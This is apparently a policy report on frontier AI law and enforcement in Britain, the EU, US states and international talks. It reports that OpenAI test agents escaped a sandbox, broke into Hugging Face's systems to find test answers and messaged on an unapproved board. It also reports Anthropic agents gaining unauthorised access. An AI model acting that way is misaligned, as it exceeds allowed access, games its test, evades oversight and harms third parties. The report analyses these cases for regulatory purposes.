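Google DeepMind has its head office in London, which gives Britain an advantage over most countries that want to regulate frontier AI. Parliament could require a laboratory in Britain to admit inspectors, hand over its records and stop a project, and British courts could enforce those orders against the company and its directors. Britain has no such powers over catastrophic risk today, and AISI's research agreement with DeepMind is a voluntary memorandum.

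The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or attach conditions to changes of control over AI companies and their intellectual property, which can include reorganisations within one corporate group. The Act might slow an attempt to move DeepMind's assets abroad, but it does not regulate model safety. Britain's general whistleblowing law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety. It probably covers more of DeepMind's London staff than SB 53 covers at a Californian laboratory, although the Commons committee considers the protection insufficient.

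A British law would have to specify which Google company it binds. For example, a team in London might design a model and launch its training on chips in an American data centre, while Google's American parent owns the chips and decides when to release the model. If the law bound whoever "trained" the model, Google could argue that the duty fell on the American company. Parliament could avoid this by covering anyone who directs a training run from Britain, but Google could then move the final decisions to California.

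A law based on location would also cover only one of the leading laboratories. The Commons committee notes that American and Chinese companies, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models. Parliament could instead cover any model offered to British users, as it did for social media in the Online Safety Act 2023, and collect fines from companies with British assets. That would be difficult in practice. Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and needs quick access to the best of them for cyber defence. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a laboratory that disliked the rules would lose less by leaving. These difficulties give ministers some reason to want an international agreement, but they don't explain why ministers have no statutory testing power over the laboratory in London.

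### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. The organisation adopted it in May 2024, after two years of negotiation that also involved the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

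The convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each state must adopt laws or other measures for this, and may scale them to the severity and probability of the harm. States must protect elections and democratic institutions, provide for transparency and oversight, and make remedies available to people whose rights an AI system has violated. Under Article 16, they must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, and must consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

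Article 3 requires a state to apply the convention in full to its own authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, the state only has to "address" the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking other appropriate measures. It must declare which it has chosen. A government that hires a laboratory to run a benefits system must therefore apply the convention in full to that system, but it can decide which measures are appropriate for the same laboratory's consumer chatbot.

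The convention's exemptions remove much of what matters for catastrophic risk. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. Like the research exclusion in the EU's AI Act, this leaves doubt about whether the rules cover a model that a laboratory uses internally for months.

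The EU, the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada have signed the convention, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. Britain signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024, and Ukraine and North Macedonia have signed since. The convention enters into force once five signatories, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It did not have enough ratifications in late 2025, and it is uncertain whether it had entered into force by December 2026. The European Parliament has approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the Council of the EU still had to give final approval when the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua reported the vote. North Macedonia planned a legal analysis before ratifying, according to Meta.mk, a news site there.

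Even in force, the convention would bind frontier developers only through national law. It would change little in the EU, because the EU intends to implement it mainly through the AI Act, which already applies. The convention has no court and no fines, and citizens could not sue a developer under it. Governments report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that.

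### The Seoul commitments and the Paris statement

Companies made more specific promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is stricter than SB 53, which does not require companies to set a limit at which they must stop. But the commitments have no enforcement mechanism, so no government could have taken Anthropic to court when, 21 months after signing, it dropped its own pledge to pause.

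At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and international bodies, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It contained no duties for developers and said little about catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain declined to sign. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, while Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. Their refusal had little legal effect, but it showed how hard it would be to get the United States to sign something stronger.

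### The dialogue between the United States and China

American and Chinese companies train nearly all the leading models, so an agreement between the two governments could cover more of those models than any treaty without them. Before Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, US officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The White House then announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries could continue their dialogue and "AI must be kept under human control". An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence policy journal, quotes both texts.

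Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel would also depend on what the governments know. If an American laboratory lost control of an agent that then attacked a Chinese company, no federal law would require the laboratory to tell Washington. California's law might require a report, but to a state office and within 15 days. The FRONTIER Act's proposed federal duty to report within 72 hours would make the channel much more useful.

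Exchanging information on how each side tests its models would be valuable for frontier safety because it could help laboratories in both countries look for the same dangerous capabilities. Neither account, as quoted in War on the Rocks, includes a promise to share test methods or results. Each government would have reasons for caution, because a good test for biological weapons skills contains dangerous information, and a country's tests reveal both what it can detect and what it may miss.

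Trump and Xi met again in China in November and agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC. VOA, the US international broadcaster, notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. It would extend a 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Involved" is a loose requirement that even an officer who approves a machine's target list after ten seconds would meet. The analyst Kitsch Liao warned VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

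None of this binds developers or provides for verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks compares the arrangements to Cold War confidence-building measures, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which were meant to prevent accidental conflict and did not restrict weapons programmes. The dialogue could be worthwhile by that standard, but it will not make either country's laboratories more careful unless the governments follow it with domestic rules.

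### Proposals for a binding agreement

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists. Its examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, help with weapons of mass destruction, and systems that copy themselves or cannot be shut down. Some of these prohibitions would bind governments, and others would bind developers through national law.

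The call demands strong enforcement but leaves negotiators to decide how to do it. This is a serious omission because a red line about behaviour is hard to check. Inspectors would need to test whether a model can copy itself, and a test that found no such ability might only mean that the testers had not tried hard enough. States that use AI for mass surveillance would also have little reason to accept a ban on it. The call's supporters can answer that a partial list is better than none, and that Washington and Beijing have already accepted human control over nuclear weapons. But with less than a month left before the deadline, governments had not agreed on a binding list.

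The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a much more specific draft treaty in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The ban would start at a hundredth of California's threshold, so training any model large enough to make a company a frontier developer there would be illegal. Existing models would remain available. The draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify.

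Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. An undeclared cluster just below the limit could therefore do little harm by itself, although someone might link several. Large data centres would be harder to monitor, because a cluster of 100,000 chips would pass 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Occasional inspections would be useless there, and the monitors would need continuous evidence of what the chips were doing.

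The best argument for MIRI's approach is that advanced chips are easier to trace than software, because very few companies make them. But the computing needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve, so the limit would have to fall too. The ban on research is the weakest part, since a small group can do important work on paper or on a few chips, and enforcing the ban would mean watching scientists and restricting what they publish. Countries outside the coalition could continue, and its members would have to decide how far to go to stop them. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist.

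War on the Rocks raises two further objections to AI arms control. Cheating is hard to detect in a technology with so many civilian uses, and governments are reluctant to reveal their capabilities or accept limits while military advantages are still uncertain. Both objections are strong against a treaty based on trust but weaker against one that relies on counting chips, though the two governments would still have to let foreign monitors into the data centres they consider most important to their security.

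The Manchester Compact is much less ambitious and more likely to be negotiated. Its four principles are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for public benefit. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The announcement doesn't call the compact a treaty or describe any penalty, so the compact would probably bind companies only where national legislatures put it into law. Its principles on incidents and independent checks overlap with what Illinois law requires from 2027 and 2028, and with the FRONTIER Act.

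Britain would still need the United States to agree, since the G20 works by consensus. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He might accept a statement as loose as the White House Accord, but it would add almost nothing to the Accord. Parliament is therefore a more dependable route for British ministers who want developers to carry a legal duty before 2028. Labour has a large majority there, and a committee has already set out the main provisions.

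## What regulators have done with their powers

By early December 2026, regulators had sent frontier developers many questions but had not publicly fined any of them under a law aimed at catastrophic risk. The AI Act's enforcement powers were four months old, and only California's of the three state laws had taken effect. The record so far is mainly of regulators gathering information, mostly about the AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

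### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office most likely sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Other reports give later dates. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law-firm note, gives 29 August, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) cites a Commission statement of 1 September. But *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman had confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests by 26 August, so the first letters must have gone out before 29 August.

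According to Mondaq, one set of letters asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other set, about training data summaries and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published such a summary or joined informal talks with the Office. The widely reported figure of 30 companies therefore has little to do with catastrophic risk.

The Commission did not say which providers received the safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). She later told the Office's scientific advisers that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether models run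 in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the requests, which it linked to the break-ins. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office judged insufficient. The requests were probably the August round, though some outlets described them as a new investigation. Virkkunen listed the same topics on 14 October, and on 9 October she had said the requests were already sent.

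The questions about the incidents themselves seem to have come later. On 9 November Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's Portuguese news report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The Office asked how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe and which models were involved. She also said the companies had answered the first round and the Office was analysing the replies. Neither those replies nor any answer to the November questions had become public by early December.

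Virkkunen said the second round was needed because the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Anthropic, for example, found its three cases of unauthorised access only by going back through more than 140,000 test runs, according to *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* on the German technology site Hardwareluxx. Developers can report only the incidents they notice, so the questions about monitoring may matter more than the incident reports.

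### Simple requests and formal decisions

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer but can challenge the decision in court. Mondaq describes a similar distinction for the AI systems that the Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model.

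The rule for general-purpose models is less clear. The 2024 text of Article 91 does not divide requests into two kinds, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. A provider that ignored an August letter could argue that the word "simple" made its answer voluntary. The Commission could then repeat the questions in a formal decision, so the provider would gain only a few weeks and would damage its relationship with the regulator. The form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic is not public, according to Hardwareluxx.

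If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can take several further steps, set out in an implementing regulation of 20 July 2026 that is reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It can evaluate a model before it opens formal proceedings. It can demand the same access that the developer's own employees have, including to the weights, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. The power over logging is valuable because a company that could watch the tests might train its next model to pass them.

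The regulation also allows interim measures. Before opening proceedings, the Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the European market if it has made a preliminary finding of a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious harm. To impose a fine, the Commission must first send its preliminary findings to the company and give the company at least 21 days to respond. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to decide on a fine. It had not publicly used any of these powers by early December.

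### Staff and speed

The AI Office had about 140 staff in June 2026, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency and a Commission cybersecurity unit also help. Forty people can read what a few leading laboratories send them and ask good questions, but they could not repeat a review of 140,000 test runs. They would have to rely on each company's account or hire outside experts to do an evaluation.

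Under the implementing regulation, the European Commission can appoint members of its AI scientific panel as evaluators without the usual call for applications. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent members, most of them academics, who serve for two years. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that escape their developers' control. Its members warned that leading laboratories have inadequate security and that many incidents may go unreported, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents.

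The Office also opened a confidential channel for employees of AI companies to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This could help uncover incidents that a company knows about but has not disclosed. The Commission has not published how many people have used the channel.

The absence of fines after four months is weak evidence that the Commission is unwilling to impose them. The Commission has enforced another technology law, the Digital Services Act, against online platforms since 2023, and its cases have been slow. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings on scam advertising only in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. If a case against an AI developer opened in January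 2027 and moved at the same speed, the preliminary findings would come in September 2029, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German newspaper report, counts more than a dozen proceedings under the Digital Services Act and fines on three companies: €550 million for AliExpress, €200 million for Temu and €120 million for X. Critics find the Commission too hesitant. The Commission answers that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines. In the same week as its findings on scam advertising, it closed another case against Meta in return for promises to improve. The AI Office may well do the same, and the result would depend on whether its staff can tell a good promise from a poor one.

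### California's first year

California's record is harder to judge than the EU's. Because incident reports are confidential, the public cannot tell how many the state has received, if any, until the first annual summary comes out in 2027. Virkkunen said in November that several American states were investigating the summer's incidents, but did not name the states. No lawsuit by California's Attorney General under SB 53 had become public by early December.

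The best-known allegation of a breach dates from February 2026, when OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had promised in the framework to add safeguards to such a model, to prevent it from deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and had released it without them. If the group was right, OpenAI broke its own framework, and therefore SB 53, about five weeks after the law took effect.

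OpenAI disagreed, saying that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. California's Department of Justice would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The dispute is a good test of a law that makes companies keep promises they write themselves. A court would have to interpret OpenAI's framework, and every ambiguity in it would help the company that drafted it. A company could also rewrite the disputed passage to protect itself next time. The law still produced some accountability, because the Midas Project could point to a specific text and OpenAI had to defend its reading in public. But litigating against a company with OpenAI's resources would have cost the state far more than the maximum fine of $1 million. The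 lack of a public case could mean that the Attorney General thought the allegation weak or the penalty too small.

### New York prepares to enforce

New York has done more to prepare for its RAISE Act than the law yet requires. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services, opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large frontier developers have until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 to register. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it and said that hiring was under way.

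DIGIT can impose some penalties itself, while the Attorney General brings the larger cases. A dedicated unit matters because these cases require lawyers who can read a safety framework and technical staff who can compare it with what the company did. Neither the Attorney General nor DIGIT has published a headcount. The list of registered companies should be the first visible result. If a large developer is missing from it in January, that would be an easy first case, since the state would only need to show that the company was covered and had not registered.

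### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised by Bot Mutiny. These demands work much like subpoenas. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

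The FTC's general power over unfair or deceptive business practices has no computing threshold and no exclusion for research. Unlike a deception claim, an unfairness claim does not require a false promise to customers. The FTC has for years brought unfairness claims against companies whose weak security exposed customers' data, and it could argue that a laboratory with weak containment likewise injures the people whose systems its AI agents break into.

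The FTC is limited mainly in the remedies it can obtain. It usually cannot impose a fine for a first offence under its general power. Instead, it normally reaches a settlement that requires the company to change its practices, often under outside audit for 20 years, and breaking the settlement costs more than $50,000 per violation. Such an order could require a laboratory to contain its models during tests, which no state law explicitly does. But the FTC does not specialise in catastrophic risk and its inquiry concerns consumers, so the inquiry might improve advertising without changing the testing environments.

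### The Hugging Face intrusion under each law

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents, built on two of its models, were meant to stay inside an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hardwareluxx reports that the test began on 9 July and that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August that about 700 agents had taken part.

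Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day. Each reporting deadline in the table runs from 20 July, on the assumption that every law applied to the incident.

| Law | Status in July 2026 | Was OpenAI's report due? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties in force, but no fines until 2 August | Probably under the Code; disputed under the Act | 25 July |
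| California's SB 53 | In force | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk | 4 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in effect | No; the test would be the same as California's | 23 July |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not yet in effect | No; the test would be the same as California's | 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July; a proposal | No; it would probably count as loss of control | 23 July |
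| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July; a proposal | No, and the bill might exclude it as a test | 4 August |
| FTC's general power | In force | No reporting duty | None |
| British law | No duty on frontier models | No | None |

Each of these reporting duties falls on OpenAI as the developer. Hugging Face would not have to report anything under them, although it was the first to detect the attack and tell the public about it.

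Under California's statute, the intrusion counts as a critical safety incident only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, because nobody died and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. METR found that the agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, which suggests that they evaded supervision. It is less clear whether they deceived anyone, because an agent can use an unguarded channel without hiding it. OpenAI might also argue that the test was designed to provoke this behaviour, but the statute exempts only tests designed to elicit the deception, and this one was designed to provoke hacking.

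SB 53 gives the state a second and probably better argument. If OpenAI promised in its published framework to contain models during internal testing, the escape could be evidence that it broke that promise, whether or not the agents were honest. The state would have to show that OpenAI failed to do something it had promised, not just that it did it badly, and whether the state could show this depends on how specific the promise was.

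According to Bot Mutiny, a legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco, claiming that the intrusion violated California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. That law applies to anyone who breaks into a computer, so it does not matter whether the model had been released. But it requires the person to act knowingly, and OpenAI can reply that no employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

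### Whether the AI Act covers a model under test

The dispute is about the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that because of this exclusion, the Act clearly does not cover these incidents. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that an agent enters service by escaping from a test.

An anonymous Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, "as was the case for Hugging Face". According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Virkkunen has gone further, telling Reuters that the Act covers the whole life cycle of such models, according to Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*.

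Scannell's argument fits the Act's text better. The duties begin when a company offers a model on the market, and a company does not offer an escaped agent to the people it harms. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", an exception Hardwareluxx mentions, but the Act defines this as a planned test outside the laboratory of how a system performs its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accident.

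The official's position also depends on whether the intrusion affected customers in the EU, which is contested. Euronews reported that it did, while Hardwareluxx reports that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages on the platform were affected. Both reports can be true, depending on what counts as an effect. A court would need to settle the question because the Commission's claim to jurisdiction rests on it.

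The Commission has easier ways into the case. If one of the two OpenAI models was already on sale in Europe, the exclusion for work before release would not apply to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code of Practice, as the Italian site Punto Informatico notes, and the Code covers a model's whole life cycle. Breaching the Code does not by itself bring a fine, but the Commission may reasonably ask whether a company that lost control of one model in testing is keeping its released models secure.

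Timing is another problem, because the intrusion took place in July and the power to fine began on 2 August. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids penalties heavier than those that applied when an offence was committed, and OpenAI would certainly raise this objection to any fine for the intrusion. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on later conduct, such as a safeguard that OpenAI still had not repaired in August or a misleading reply to the requests.

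Even if the Commission's interpretation prevails, the Act would cover a model in testing only after it had escaped and done some harm in Europe. A laboratory with equally poor containment would face no enforcement if, by luck, its agents did not escape. The Court of Justice could rule on the interpretation only if the Commission adopted a decision and a company challenged it, or if a national court referred the question.

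### What a breach could cost

The table compares the highest fines that could apply to a hypothetical developer with yearly turnover of $40 billion, or about $110 million a day.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine | Equivalent turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | In force | 3% of turnover: $1.2 billion | 11 days |
| California | In force | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| New York and Illinois | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 13 minutes, then 39 |
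| FRONTIER Act, ordinary breach | Proposal | $1 million per violation per day | 13 minutes for each day |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | Proposal | $10 million per violation per day | About 2 hours for each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order | Proposal | $20 million per day | About 4 hours for each day |

California would have to prove 1,200 separate violations to match the EU's maximum. The daily penalties in the federal bills would add up faster, reaching $1.2 billion after the developer had defied an order for 120 days under the FRONTIER Act or 60 days under the AI Kill Switch Act. These penalties are meant for a company that keeps disobeying, and one that complied within a day or two would pay little.

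The likelihood of a fine matters too. If the developer saw only a 1% chance of paying $300 million, a quarter of the maximum, its expected cost would be $3 million, three times what California could collect for a violation it was certain to prove. The state fines would probably affect this developer mainly through publicity and the cost of the lawsuit.

An order that keeps a model off the market could cost the developer more than any of these fines. If the developer earned a fifth of its turnover in Europe and had to withdraw its main product there for three months, it would lose up to $2 billion in sales. Unlike the three states, the Commission already has the power to issue such an order.

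## How the laboratories have responded to the rules

All five leading American laboratories have published new or revised safety frameworks since the AI Act's duties began in August 2025, and four have signed the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice. It is harder to tell whether they also behave differently where no law requires it. A company that follows European rules when it sells in Europe is only complying with the law. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* distinguishes this direct legal reach from the other ways companies outside the EU adopt EU standards. The test of a Brussels effect is therefore what a company does outside the EU that no law there requires, and the same test works for California.

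### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. It also listed xAI, for the Safety and Security chapter only. Many of the others are small firms, and being listed is little evidence that a company develops frontier models, because the Commission lets companies sign the safety chapter even if they have no model with systemic risk. About 26 companies signed at the start, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A few small firms have since disappeared from the list, but no leading laboratory has.

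Companies had practical reasons to sign the EU code of practice. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The AI Office still questioned two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2026, though this followed serious incidents.

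Meta refused to sign the Code eight days after it came out. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Kaplan has a point, because the Code covers a model's whole life cycle, while the Act excludes research before release and Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. But Meta gained little legal freedom by refusing, since Article 55 binds it anyway.

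xAI objected to the Code's copyright rules and will have to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency. For catastrophic risk, the chapter it signed is the one that matters.

None of the big Chinese developers appears on the list of signatories. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Wikipedia article, names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as companies that have not signed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares company frameworks with the Code's measures, found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai in November 2025. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had promised in Seoul 18 months earlier to publish one. These companies may have sent documents to the Commission privately, but their public conduct gives no sign of a Brussels effect.

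### One document or two

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate document for regulators and kept their voluntary policies beside it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. Much of it comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary policy, and the top two tiers for cyberattacks use nearly the same words as that policy's "High" and "Critical" levels. The new parts closely follow the Californian and EU rules. The threshold of $1 billion in damage and the promise to publish material changes within 30 days come from California. The six-monthly decision on whether to update each Model Report and the exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one come from the EU.

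OpenAI's document applies the same main procedures everywhere, including one set of risk tiers for every covered model, but its paperwork varies by region. Updates to Model Reports are required only for models subject to the AI Act, so OpenAI would not have to update the report for a model it never offered in Europe. OpenAI Ireland is responsible for compliance with the EU Code, and OpenAI OpCo is responsible for compliance with SB 53.

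The new document, which now counts under SB 53, may also have made the law easier for OpenAI to satisfy. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safety mitigations and says that it "may" seek input from outside experts. In February, the Midas Project relied on the Preparedness Framework when it accused OpenAI of breaking its promises. OpenAI describes that framework as the foundation of its approach, with practices that go beyond legal requirements, so a breach of it alone would probably no longer be a breach of SB 53.

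Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The voluntary policy's current thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. Under the compliance framework, Anthropic also assesses cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats.

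Anthropic wrote that the law ensured safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it dropped its pledge to pause. It announced the change openly, so this did not contradict its earlier claim. But the pledge was in its voluntary policy, where the statute did not protect it. A company that writes both a voluntary policy and a document covered by the statute can put its boldest promises in the policy, which no Attorney General can enforce.

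Google has kept a single framework, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and version 3.1 contains no geographic limit. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, tentatively welcomes the absence of a separate compliance document. Version 3.1 adds "tracked capability levels", which prompt an assessment when a model could do significant harm but has not reached the threshold for severe harm. Google now also promises stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, a yearly review of the framework and a yearly check on whether it has followed it. The GovAI post criticises the new governance section for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

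Google doesn't present its framework as a compliance document, but some of the wording is very close to the Code's. The Future of Life Institute summarizes the Code as requiring a company to define responsibility for risk "across all organizational levels", and Google now describes responsibilities as allocated "across all levels of the organization". Google's yearly check on adherence also matches a duty in the Code. Google may have a fuller version of the framework for the AI Office, since a signatory only has to publish a summary.

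Meta issued its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta describes it as a more rigorous version of its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework. In the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the company says its new model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the "high risk" level before it added safeguards. SB 53 requires a framework and a report when a model is released, so both documents are what one would expect from a company that follows Californian law and rejects the EU Code.

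xAI published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, 18 days after the AI Act's duties began. The timing suggests a response to the Act, but xAI had already released a draft in February.

The companies' new frameworks are longer than the old ones, but not always stricter. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that all five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It judged that these frameworks still have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The Institute campaigns for stricter regulation, but the vague wording in OpenAI's and Google's documents supports its judgement.

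### Manipulation as a natural experiment

Companies' treatment of large-scale manipulation in their frameworks helps distinguish the EU's influence from California's. The EU's Code requires signatories to assess this risk, but the California, New York and Illinois laws do not include it. If the Code influenced which risks companies track, signatories should have added manipulation to their frameworks after July 2025, and Meta, which did not sign, should not have.

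| Company | Signed the Code's safety chapter | Tracked manipulation in June 2025 | Tracks it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |

The table leaves out xAI, which had only a draft framework in June 2025.

OpenAI's change is the most revealing. Marchetti notes in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that OpenAI removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company restored it a year later, but only in the compliance document. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced its framework in December 2025, when SB 53 was the immediate concern. By July 2026, shortly before the Commission's power to fine began, Anthropic's description of the same framework included it.

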